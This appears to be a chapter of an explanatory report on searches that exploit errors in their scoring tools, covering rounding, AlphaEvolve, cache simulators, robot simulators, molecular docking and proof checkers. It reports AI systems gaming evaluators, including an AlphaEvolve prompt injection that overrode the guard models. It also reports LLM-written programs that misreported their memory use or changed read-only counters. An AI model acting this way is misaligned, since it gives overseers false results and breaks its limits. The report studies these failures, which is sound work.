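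## Case reports from scoring programs and floating-point arithmetic

In the calculator experiments, researchers planted the errors. Searches in mathematics and software engineering have also reached errors that nobody planted, usually in the program that scores the candidates. Some of these errors come from how computers normally handle numbers.

### A rounding error that wins a search

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. The standard double-precision format has 53 significant binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. When an exact result needs more digits, the computer rounds it to the nearest number the format can represent. The gaps between these numbers grow with their size. Just above 1 the gap is about 0.0000000000000002, and above 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992,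 it is 2, so the format cannot represent odd whole numbers beyond that point. If a result is exactly halfway between two neighbours, the computer rounds to the one whose last binary digit is zero.

The expression (x + 1) − x equals 1 for every x. In double precision, it gives the following results near 2^53.

| x | Exact value of x + 1 | Stored value of x + 1 | Result of (x + 1) − x |
|---|---|---|---|
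| 9007199254740991 | 9007199254740992 | 9007199254740992 | 1 |
| 9007199254740992 | 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 | 0 |
| 9007199254740994 | 9007199254740995 | 9007199254740996 | 2 |
| 9007199254740996 | 9007199254740997 | 9007199254740996 | 0 |

A search that maximizes this expression over all double-precision numbers ends at an x with a score of 2, the highest score rounding allows. Nearly half of these numbers give 0, because adding any of them to 1 gives exactly 1 after rounding, and the search discards them. Only about one in 4,100 gives 2, so a search that draws at random from the whole format needs about 4,100 attempts on average to find one. If the agent draws x from between zero and a million instead, it never finds one.

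This behaviour is correct under the rules of floating-point arithmetic, unlike the Pentium's wrong quotients, and every standard computer reproduces it. The mistake is to treat the computed result as the exact value of the expression.

### Polygons with corners in almost the same place

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve looks for mathematical objects by evolving computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new program. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). For most of them, each program was itself a search procedure that had a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One call to the language model could therefore lead to millions of candidates, all scored by the same code,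 which makes this adaptive search under very high search pressure.

The paper's conclusions describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. These flaws included evaluators that checked a condition at a limited number of points when it had to hold everywhere, and unreliable answers from cheap language models.

The best-documented case concerns Paul Erdős's question of whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance. According to Tao's (2025) blog post *math discovery at scale*, the first evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a small tolerance. AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the corners in almost the same place, so their distances from another corner fell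 within the tolerance and the polygon got a high score without answering the question.

The tolerance is unlikely to cause errors when a polygon's corners are well separated, because four unequal distances rarely agree to many decimal places by accident. But a search can also reach polygons whose corners are very close together, where unequal distances can differ by less than the tolerance and be counted as equal.

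The paper describes a stricter score, which sets the polygon's diameter to 1 and divides each corner's error by the square of the shortest side. If two neighbouring corners are a millionth of the diameter apart, this multiplies the error by a trillion, so crowding the corners together no longer helps. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew existed, but it found none in which every corner has four.

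### Other loopholes in the AlphaEvolve project

The team's first problem was to find a function whose smallest overlap with copies of itself, shifted by up to 1, was as large as possible relative to the function's overall size. Earlier work had proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The team let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the necessary integrals numerically. Every time, AlphaEvolve eventually proposed a highly irregular function whose integrals were estimated so inaccurately that it received an impossibly high score.

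Numerical integration is vulnerable to this because it estimates the area under a curve from its height at a limited number of points. A routine that uses 1,000 points gives the same estimate for a curve that is high everywhere as for one with equally high, narrow spikes at exactly those points. The method works well on the smooth curves people usually give it. Georgiev and colleagues would now restrict the search to step functions with fixed step sizes, which cannot contain such spikes.

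In the moving sofa problem, the team anticipated that the search could exploit gaps in the evaluator's checks. The task is to find the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor of width 1. Each candidate is a path, given as a list of positions. An evaluator that checked only those positions would accept a sofa that cut through the wall between them. The team therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor for the whole path. AlphaEvolve then came within 0.02 percent of the optimal shape. For a three-dimensional version, the strict method guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, slightly below the ordinary estimate of 1.84 but still above the 1.77 estimated for the best earlier design.

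A more careful evaluator usually takes longer. For one problem, the team compared a fast floating-point evaluator, which it called "leaky", with a slower one that used exact fractions. In a search with a time limit, a fast, leaky evaluator raises the risk because it makes more errors per candidate and lets the search score more candidates. Tao notes that it took considerable human effort to design an evaluator that the search could not exploit. He recommends exact or interval arithmetic, which "Proved ways to check or correct a tool's answers" covers.

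Even an evaluator that scores every test case correctly can miss errors if it tests too few cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the team asked for a method that worked on grids of every size but tested only perfect-square sizes. AlphaEvolve produced programs that were optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent on other sizes. This resembles the Python program that passed its tests because none of them contained a decimal.

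A surprising result sometimes comes from the researchers' mistake rather than an error in the tool. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, the team expected AlphaEvolve's search to confirm that a certain set of inequalities was the best possible, but it could not reach the expected score. When the mathematicians inspected its polynomials, they realized they had overlooked a condition in the problem and that stronger inequalities might be true. Another mathematician later proved these stronger inequalities.

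### Persuading the guards

The project also includes a case of knowing exploitation. The team invented a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third is truthful only about the prize behind Door A. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions and then opens a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and the evaluator measured average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

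AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that would always win $110 against guards who followed their rules. The strategy averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards often misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then proposed a prompt injection, a message intended to override a model's instructions, and wrote that "we attack the framework of the simulation itself". In its final question, it announced a critical system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth, which won $110 every time.

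The winning program works only if the guards abandon their roles when told to. A guard who kept lying would give a false answer to its direct question about the prize. The evaluator therefore gave its highest score to a program that no longer solved the puzzle, ranking it above a correct strategy that scored $83.

The written plan shows that the system recognized what it was doing, but the paper reports no such record for the polygons or the irregular functions. Georgiev and colleagues' phrase that AlphaEvolve "figured out a way to cheat" describes the outcome and is not evidence that the language model understood the flaw. The evolutionary process keeps high-scoring programs whether or not the model knows why they score well, so these cases could be blind selection, ordinary adaptive search or knowing exploitation.

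### When a tolerance decides a record

Small differences between evaluators can also affect comparisons between published results. One popular benchmark is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThetaEvolve* that OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, lets circles overlap or cross the edge by up to one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's check is strict, so the two programs' results are for slightly different problems.

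Shrinking every radius by 0.000001 removes any such violation and lowers the total by 0.000026. ThetaEvolve's total of 2.63598308 exceeds AlphaEvolve's 2.63586276 by about 0.00012, so it would still lead after this correction. Its lead over a third system, ShinkaEvolve, is only 0.00000025, about a hundredth of what the tolerance could add to a total, so that lead is meaningful only if both results have passed the same check.

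Wang and colleagues also found typographical errors in a published AlphaEvolve evaluator for a different problem. They corrected the errors, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. An evaluator is itself a program and can contain errors, so a search can find excellent solutions to a problem other than the intended one.

### Cache programs that reported too little memory

A cache stores a limited amount of data for fast access, and an eviction rule determines what to remove when the cache is full. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write eviction rules as programs. They tested each rule in a cache simulator on ten recordings of storage traffic, measuring how often requested data was missing from the cache. The baseline was a rule that removes the oldest item first.

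Each program had to report how much memory it used for its own notes about each item. According to the paper's main text, several programs from a search of fifty rounds, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes per item while using up to 40. The simulator relied on the reported number and let in more items than the cache could fit, which made the rules look better. This advantage is larger when items are small. If each item took up 100 bytes, the cache would hold about 21 percent too many, but at 4,000 bytes the excess would be only 0.6 percent.

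The researchers discovered the problem by reading the programs. After they corrected the reports by hand, the best rule still beat the baseline by 1.2 to 13.66 percent, so the search had also found a real improvement.

The paper's appendix gives different figures for this search and attributes the false reports to all fifty programs, which would change the explanation. If every program under-reported by about the same amount, the error came from the language model's habits and barely affected which program won, but if only some did, the search favoured them.

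Ten more rules came from Claude Code, an agent that could also explore the simulator's source code. According to the main text, four of the ten changed counters they were only allowed to read. One contained a double free, an attempt to release the same piece of memory twice, which can crash a program. It passed because the simulator has two ways of removing an item, the evaluator used only one, and the bug was in the other.

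Unlike a false memory report, the double free had no effect on the score, so the search neither favoured nor avoided it.

### Noise and crashed servers at Google DeepMind

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activity as input, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One large run generated and scored about 2,500 designs. The evaluator trained each design and measured its errors on a validation set, separate from both the training data and the final test data.

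The same design can do better or worse depending on the random numbers that start its training. Kramár and colleagues believe a large early improvement in the run came from selecting lucky results. They also found that the final programs improved less on the test data than the validation scores had suggested. This is an example of the optimizer's curse. If all 2,500 designs had been equally good and their scores had differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best score would have been about 3.5 standard deviations too favourable.

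Their remedy was to train each design several times from different random starts. Averaging four runs halves the noise and the expected overestimate. The search had also made real progress, closing about half of the gap in test error between the original design and the best performance they considered possible.

In a separate project, the team used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's protections. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success. AlphaEvolve sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers running the model, which then returned no response. The team mitigated the problem by counting missing responses as failures.

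In both projects, the researchers tracked more than the score. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking measures that the search does not optimize and doing a small run to expose faults before starting a larger one. Averaging repeated runs would not have helped with prompts that crashed the server every time.

### Networks that are safe only in ideal arithmetic

Rounding also affects tools that are supposed to give proofs. A neural network verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input, such as slightly altering the pixels of an image, can change the network's answer. These proofs often assume that the network computes with exact numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic.

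In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this gap has practical consequences. They developed an efficient search for inputs on which a trained network violates a verifier's guarantee. They also constructed networks for which another type of verifier gave false guarantees, although that type should fail only by reaching no conclusion.

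*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that accounting for rounding inside the verifier does not fully solve the problem, because a verifier that correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic may still not bound the deployed network's output. One reason is that floating-point results depend on the order of operations. In double precision, (1 + 2^53) − 2^53 gives 0 because rounding the first sum loses the 1, while 1 + (2^53 − 2^53) gives 1. If the verifier uses the second order and the deployed system uses the first, the verifier can prove that the result is exactly 1 while the deployed system computes 0.

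The paper turns this into an attack by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable.

In both studies, people who knew how rounding works built the failures on purpose. This proves that the errors exist and that someone can reach them, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary search would reach them. An ordinary training process has no obvious reason to produce a network that detects the order of its own additions. In a network without such a mechanism, rounding errors are usually tiny and change the answer only when two options are almost tied.

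Some searches lead towards such ties. An engineer who looks for the largest change that a verifier certifies as safe will end at the edge of the safe range, where a tiny error can matter. Someone who generates many networks and keeps only those with a certificate also selects for false certificates, though neither study measured how strong this selection is.

### Why these cases do not give an error rate

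Estimating how often search selects a tool error requires knowing how many searches were run and how many produced a false winner. Case reports describe some false winners but give neither total. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Those figures cover only final results, after the team had repaired its evaluators, so they do not show how many runs found a loophole first. Kramár and colleagues call surprising failures "common" without giving a number.

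The cache experiment comes closest to measuring how often searches select a fault, but it counted faulty programs rather than searches. Four of ten programs changed protected counters, and one of ten contained a double free. With samples this small, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the underlying rates are roughly 12 to 74 percent for the first fault and 0.3 to 45 percent for the second. The results also come from only one model writing for one simulator.

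Published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers are more likely to describe a striking failure than an uneventful run, which makes loopholes look more common than they are. But reports also undercount errors that are hard to notice. A score above a proved maximum or a polygon with its corners bunched together is obviously wrong, while a false score slightly above the previous record looks like success and goes unreported unless someone checks the winning result independently. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

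To get a useful count, researchers would have to fix the number of searches in advance, vary how many candidates each search scores, and recheck every winner with a slower, more accurate evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues had two suitable evaluators for the problem where they compared floating-point arithmetic with exact fractions, but they did not report how often the two disagreed about a winner.

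## Simulators and physical models compared with the real world

When the tool is a simulator or a physical model, a team can check its scores with real-world tests, which are slower but more accurate. They can run the selected controller on a real robot or synthesize the selected molecule, then compare the measurement with the tool's score. If that takes too long, they can use a more detailed model instead.

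### Swimming on numerical errors

Some of the oldest cases come from researchers who evolve virtual creatures by repeatedly varying the ones that move best in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects their anecdotes. In one, Karl Sims tried to evolve swimmers in a simulator that used Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each short time step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up when a body part moved fast. Evolution produced creatures that twitched small parts rapidly and swam on the energy these errors added.

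Ordinary tests would miss this fault because the error is much smaller when parts swing slowly. The energy of a part swinging freely without friction should stay constant, but each Euler step multiplies it by 1 + (2πd/T)², where d is the step length and T is the time per swing. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a part that takes 6.3 seconds per swing gains about 10 percent in energy over ten seconds. If the part swings ten times as fast, its energy grows about 21,000-fold in the same time.

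In another case, the simulator saved computing time by taking coarser steps for creatures with fewer cells. Changing a creature's body size therefore also changed how accurately the simulator scored it, and evolution selected creatures that benefited from the inaccuracy.

Nobody built these creatures. The researchers recognized the errors because the movements were physically unrealistic.

### A pattern that is stiff only in the model

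Structural engineers found a more regular fault in topology optimization, in which a program searches for the stiffest layout of a part that uses a given amount of material. The program divides the part into small squares and makes each one solid or empty. It estimates stiffness with the finite element method, which calculates how far certain points, called nodes, move under load and interpolates between them. In the simplest version, each square is one element and its four corners are the nodes.

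This method greatly overrates a checkerboard of solid and empty squares:

1. In a real checkerboard, neighbouring solid squares touch only at their corners. A corner has no width, so it can carry almost no load, and the whole pattern is extremely weak.
2. In the model, two solid squares that meet at a corner share a node, so they cannot separate there.
3. When a load stretches the pattern evenly, the two solid squares at each node pull on it with equal force in opposite directions. The node is in balance, so the model predicts no extra movement at the corners.
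4. Each solid square then resists as much as it would inside a solid plate. The model therefore gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of a solid plate for half the material, in every direction.

No real pattern that fills half the area can match the stiffness that the simulation estimates for a checkerboard. Parallel bars keep half the solid plate's stiffness along their length but none across it. A real pattern that is equally stiff in every direction can keep at most a quarter. An optimizer that puts material wherever it raises the estimated stiffness will therefore tend to fill parts of the design with checkerboards, especially where loads come from several directions.

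The same error can be calculated exactly for heat flow. Suppose a checkerboard is made of two materials, one of which conducts heat 10,000 times as well as the other. Its true conductivity is the geometric mean of the two, which is 1 percent of the better conductor's. A model with one simple element per square gives the ordinary average instead, about 50 percent, which is 50 times too high.

Repeating the search with smaller squares does not help, because the same error occurs with squares of any size and the optimizer can draw a finer checkerboard. Elements that also track rotation at the nodes give the same false stiffness, though some more elaborate elements reduce it. An engineer can expose the error by keeping the finished layout fixed and dividing every square into many elements, so the model can calculate what happens near the corners. A program can also forbid checkerboards, since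 their cause is known and the pattern is easy to recognize.

### Robots trained in a simulator

Robot engineers often train a policy, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands, in a simulator, because real trials are slow and can damage the machine. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call the resulting overestimate of the policy's real-world performance the simulation optimization bias.

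They start from the fact that an engineer doesn't know the robot's exact physical properties, such as its masses and friction. These properties follow some probability distribution, and J(θ) is the average performance of policy θ over that distribution. The engineer cannot calculate J(θ) exactly, so she draws n sets of properties at random, builds a simulator for each and uses the policy's average performance in those simulators, Ĵₙ(θ). The bias is

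E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ)

where E is the average over random draws of the n simulators and each maximum is over all policies.

The bias is never negative, for the same reason as in the optimizer's curse. In any set of simulators, the highest-scoring policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy, θ*, whose score is unbiased. Therefore

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*)

Here the noise comes from uncertain physics, such as a wrong friction value, which affects some policies more than others.

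The paper illustrates the bias with a catapult that stands on either Mars or Venus. Its passenger wants the lowest possible flight and can only adjust the spring. In a simplified version, the two planets are equally likely, the ideal setting is 0 on Mars and 10 on Venus, and the height in metres is the square of the distance from the ideal setting. The best compromise is 5, which gives a height of 25 metres on either planet. The table shows the results if the passenger instead simulates a random sample of planets and chooses the setting with the lowest average height.

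| Planets simulated | Average height predicted for the chosen setting | Average height in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 50 m |
| 2 | 12.5 m | 37.5 m |
| 10 | 22.5 m | 27.5 m |
| 30 | 24.2 m | 25.8 m |

The bias is the difference between the predicted height and the best achievable height. It is 25 metres with one simulated planet and 0.8 metres with 30. The gap between the predicted height and the height the passenger actually reaches is twice as large, because the chosen setting is also worse than the best one. In the paper's version, which uses physical values for gravity and the spring, the bias is about 0.9 metres with 30 simulated planets.

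Muratore and colleagues prove that the best policy's expected score in simulation never rises as the number of simulators grows, so tailoring a policy to fewer simulators can make it look better. Suppose an engineer has ten simulators and makes ten sets of nine by leaving out a different one each time. If she tailors a policy to each set, those ten policies will on average score at least as well on their own sets as a single policy does on all ten simulators.

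Their training method uses this result to decide when to stop. It trains a candidate policy on one set of simulators, then trains several reference policies on new sets and measures how much better each reference does than the candidate on the set that reference was trained on. This favors the references, so the comparison should, on average, overstate how far the candidate falls short of the best policy. If the shortfall could still exceed a chosen limit, the method starts again with more simulators. The comparison is less reliable if training fails to find good reference policies, and training so many policies takes a lot of computation.

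The team then tested policies on two real machines without further training. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Each policy had 40 trials on the first machine and 10 on the second. Policies trained in a single simulator with the manufacturer's values had solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained on many random variants of the simulator worked on the real machines in most cases.

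Random variation helps because a policy that relies on one exact friction value does badly in simulators with other values. It does not protect against an effect missing from every simulator. All the policies did worse than expected with the pole, which the researchers attributed to something they had not modelled, possibly wear in a plastic gear. Their guarantee also assumes that the real machine lies within the range of simulated ones, which nobody can ensure. The single-simulator policies failed in reality, but the trials do not show how much of that failure came from search and how much from the model's inaccuracy alone, because the researchers did not vary how hard the training optimized each policy.

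Later work supports improving the model as well as varying it. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 project in which random variation alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. The engineers first had to improve their model of its motors, then vary only what remained uncertain. Another method uses data from the robot to adjust the range of simulators until simulated movements match real ones.

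### Errors that real data do not reveal

Comparing a simulator with reality can miss an error if the agent measures only the results of actions the simulator recommends. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, study simulators that fitted past data but have become wrong because the world changed. Their example is a retailer that uses a simulator to decide how much stock to order. If demand rises and a shop sells out, the retailer doesn't learn whether customers would have bought more.

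A simulator's overestimates are easier to correct than its underestimates. A shop that places a large order because the simulator overrated it will fail to sell the stock and discover the error. If the simulator underrates the order, the shop never tries it, and more sales data from the usual orders may not change the estimate. Accurate predictions for the chosen options are therefore no evidence that the simulator ranked the rejected ones correctly.

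Parikh and colleagues prove that the loss from such a hidden change can grow with the square of time. For example, if an untried order would earn $1 more than the usual one in the first week, $2 more in the second, and so on, a shop that keeps placing the usual order loses $55 over ten weeks and $5,050 over a hundred. The retailer can detect the change by assigning other orders at random to a sample of shops for a fixed period. This costs money, though, and if nothing has changed since the retailer fitted the simulator, no strategy does better than following it.

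The team compared strategies in a simulated fleet of vending machines. When unsold stock cost little, no strategy beat the original policy by more than a few percent. When unsold stock was expensive and a hidden shift in demand affected only a few machines, updating the simulator from ordinary sales data worked best. If demand had instead shifted at many machines, strategies that ran experiments did best in most scenarios. The fleet was itself simulated, so a different strategy might work best with real vending machines.

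### Docking billions of molecules

Drug discovery combines much larger searches with laboratory tests of the top candidates. Many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein, so chemists look for small molecules that fit into a pocket on its surface. Molecular docking software places each molecule in the pocket in many positions and shapes and uses simplified physics to estimate how strongly it would bind. Chemists then obtain some of the best-scoring molecules and test them.

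The number of molecules available for such a search rose from 3.5 million in 2016 to more than 29 billion by 2023, because suppliers began to list molecules they had never made but could easily synthesize on request. The scoring has to be fast. In one search of 1.3 billion molecules, the program spent roughly two seconds of computing on each molecule, trying it in about 3,400 orientations and an average of 235 shapes.

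Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, examined how the top of the ranking changes as the library grows. They docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three proteins, then drew random subsets of different sizes, starting at 100,000. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in library size. The best score improved faster than that in the larger libraries.

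The researchers found that the molecules responsible were docking artifacts, which score well because of a gap or approximation in the scoring method. Some would have to bend into a strained shape to fit the pocket. For others, the program had underestimated the energy needed to strip away the surrounding water, or had assigned the wrong electric charges to the atoms. Many were scored as the wrong tautomer, a structure the molecule would not normally have, because the program had put a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. In the search of 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, more than 98 percent of the top 100 molecules had this fault. Artifacts almost disappeared below the top 100,000.

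The 98 percent figure comes from inspecting the molecules' structures, not from laboratory tests. It shows that the program gave its best scores to wrongly drawn structures, though some of the real molecules might still bind.

Lyu and colleagues distinguish these rare artifacts from the much more common molecules that score somewhat too well because docking is imprecise. The common errors are spread through the ranking like ordinary noise, while the artifacts are concentrated at the very top, as in a search with heavy-tailed errors. Researchers can fix each artifact once they find it, but the faults differ from protein to protein. The artifacts are also too rare for the usual checks to catch reliably. For one receptor, the team tested its set-up on 47 known binders and 2,050 decoys, molecules that should not bind. If one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact, a set of 2,050 has only about a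 2 percent chance of containing one.

### Choosing below the very top

The cost of synthesis means most projects can test only a fixed number of molecules, such as 100, however large the library is. The next table uses the researchers' illustrative rate of one artifact per 100,000 molecules and assumes that every artifact outranks every correctly scored molecule. The last column shows their proposed remedy of taking 20 molecules from each of five bands of the ranking: 1 to 100, 101 to 1,000, 1,001 to 10,000, 10,001 to 100,000, and 100,001 to a million.

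| Library | Artifacts | Share of artifacts in the top 100 | Share of artifacts when picks come from all five bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 10 million | 100 | 100% | 20% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100% | 60% |

In the researchers' own simulations, artifacts and other molecules had overlapping scores. Spreading the picks reduced the share of artifacts in the larger libraries from 100 percent to 25–50 percent.

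Choosing lower-ranked molecules from a very large library may only slightly reduce the hit rate, the share of tested molecules that bind. Earlier laboratory tests of about 500 molecules against each of two receptors showed that the hit rate rises with the docking score and then levels off. In a library of a billion, hundreds of thousands of molecules can score well enough to be on this plateau. Spreading the picks over a small library would lower the hit rate more, because its top million includes molecules with mediocre scores.

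### Larger libraries, better hit rates

*The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that laboratory results improved with a larger library, whereas they should have worsened if the larger library had only brought more artifacts to the top. The target was AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to break down certain antibiotics. Researchers docked 1.7 billion molecules and tested 1,521 of them, then compared the results with an earlier search in which they had docked 99 million and tested 44. The hit rate in the larger search was about twice as high, and the best inhibitors were more potent.

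According to the commentary *Virtual screening. Validated*, the hit rate was 22.4 percent in the larger search and 11.4 percent in the smaller one. This doubling is weak evidence by itself. The smaller search produced only five hits from 44 molecules, so the 95 percent confidence interval for its hit rate runs from about 4 to 25 percent. The study found that hit rates became stable only after several hundred tests. The searches also differed in how the researchers selected molecules, since the larger one included some picked by score alone and some by hand.

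Better evidence comes from a search of 13.2 billion molecules against the same enzyme. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) compared 187 molecules from this library with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the library of 1.7 billion. The larger library yielded 27 inhibitors of a given strength, and the smaller one yielded 11. If the two libraries were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. The strongest inhibitor from the larger library was almost four times as potent as the strongest from the smaller one.

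Laboratory results can also be wrong. Some of the comparisons count weak inhibitors, which researchers have to test at high concentrations, where molecules may clump together and block an enzyme without fitting its pocket. The team tested ten of the strongest inhibitors that seemed likely to clump, using a detergent that breaks up clumps, and found none that did. Clumping therefore probably does not explain the difference between the libraries.

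### How both results can hold

Lyu and colleagues counted artifacts at the very top of the raw ranking. The hit rates come from molecules that chemists chose, after filtering, from a wider range of high scores. A larger library can have more artifacts at the very top and still contain better candidates just below them.

Comparing ranks as fractions of the library makes this clearer. From earlier searches against three proteins, Mailhot and colleagues conclude that a cut-off around the top 1 in 100,000 gives the highest hit rate while avoiding artifacts. In their experience, artifacts begin to appear at cut-offs stricter than the top 1 in a million. Applying these fractions to four libraries gives the following numbers.

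| Library | Molecules above 1 in a million, where artifacts appear | Molecules between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | about 4 | about 30 |
| 99 million | 99 | 891 |
| 1.7 billion | 1,700 | 15,300 |
| 13.2 billion | 13,200 | 118,800 |

If a chemist always tests the top 100 molecules, almost all of them would fall in the region with artifacts once the library grew from 3.5 million to 99 million, and they would fall much deeper in it as the library grew further. The band below that region would contain about 30 molecules in the smallest library and more than 100,000 in the largest. Many of these are near-copies or closely resemble known drugs, so a small library may not contain 100 distinct, new molecules in this band. The chemist would then have to test lower-scoring molecules, which have a lower hit rate.

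One simple rule also removed many artifacts before anyone synthesized them. AmpC binds almost only negatively charged molecules, so the team considered only those. In the search of 1.7 billion molecules, more than 96 percent of a group of 727 top scorers were negatively charged, and most of the others were artifacts. A chemist working on a protein with less obvious preferences would not have such a simple rule.

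The search of 13.2 billion molecules applied several more filters to about 50,000 that scored highly. The researchers removed those whose hydrogen bonds did not match the enzyme, grouped the rest by similarity into 6,941 families and excluded those close to known inhibitors. They then examined the remaining candidates by eye and selected 303, of which the supplier managed to make 241. Of these, 106 inhibited the enzyme at least weakly. This 44 percent hit rate depended on the filters and the chemists' judgment as well as docking, and would probably have been lower with docking alone.

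Both results therefore depend on the protein. Almost all of the top 100 molecules for the sigma-2 receptor were artifacts, while this laboratory has studied the enzyme AmpC for decades and knows how to filter for it. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* found a similar benefit on another protein, where a library of 2.6 billion molecules yielded more potent molecules than one of 7 million. The researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, too few to compare hit rates reliably.

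### When fewer queries do not mean less selection

Docking every molecule in a library of 13.2 billion takes more computing than most university laboratories have, so Mailhot and colleagues also tried an adaptive search. Their program, ChemSTEP, starts with a random sample, picks 100 dissimilar molecules that scored well, finds the molecules in the library most similar to them, and docks about a million of those. It then repeats the process from the new high scorers. After docking about 27 million molecules, or 0.2 percent of the library, it had found 84 percent of the molecules above the chosen score.

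By the researchers' measure, this was equivalent to docking about 11 billion molecules. Counting only queries would understate the search pressure by a factor of 400, so a limit on search should count the candidates the search effectively covers rather than its calls to the tool.

Stopping ChemSTEP early raised the hit rate for the more potent inhibitors. The search first finds molecules with many high-scoring relatives, and the researchers suggest that these families are more likely to contain strong binders. A molecule that scores far better than all its relatives may deserve more suspicion, though a whole family can also share a fault such as a misplaced hydrogen atom.

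## Case reports from proof checkers

A laboratory test can show that docking software overrated a molecule, but no experiment can show whether a mathematical proof is correct. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them. AI systems now write some proofs that run to millions of lines. Nobody can read these in full, so people rely on programs called proof checkers.

### What a proof checker does

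In Lean, a proof checker, an author writes definitions, a statement and a proof as computer code. Lean expands this code into a fully explicit proof, and a small part of the program, the kernel, checks that every step follows the rules of Lean's logic. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including the notation and the procedures that fill in routine steps, and mistakes there can't let an invalid proof through as long as the kernel checks the result. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however many failed attempts came before it.

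A proof checker is one of the most reliable tools an agent can consult. A proof covers every case in its statement, whereas a test suite tries a program on only some inputs. Users can also export a proof as a data file and check it with a separately written kernel, such as nanoda. In *Riemann con leche*, Lean developer Joachim Breitner (2026) recalls that this approach worked well for many years and that people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through.

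Such a bug in a kernel has unusually broad consequences because, in standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that gets the kernel to accept one contradiction can therefore "prove" any conjecture, whereas the Pentium's missing table entries affected only certain divisions.

The kernel also checks only whether a proof establishes a particular formal statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) stresses that the kernel does not check whether that statement is the one its author intended. Someone who concludes from an accepted proof that a conjecture is true could be wrong for any of the reasons in the table.

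| Failure | What happens | Would a second kernel help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the kernel | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | Yes, unless the same proof also gets past the second kernel |
| Weak wrapper | The software around the kernel gives it the wrong statement or misreports its verdict | Not if the same software prepares the second kernel's input |
| Wrong formal statement | The kernel correctly accepts a proof of something other than what people meant | No |

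### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI assistance, that both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted.

The disproof was invalid. Lean's creator explains what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour and later released corrected versions. The kernel had skipped a check on part of a complicated type of definition, so it accepted a malformed one. De Moura describes this as a programming error, not a flaw in Lean's logic.

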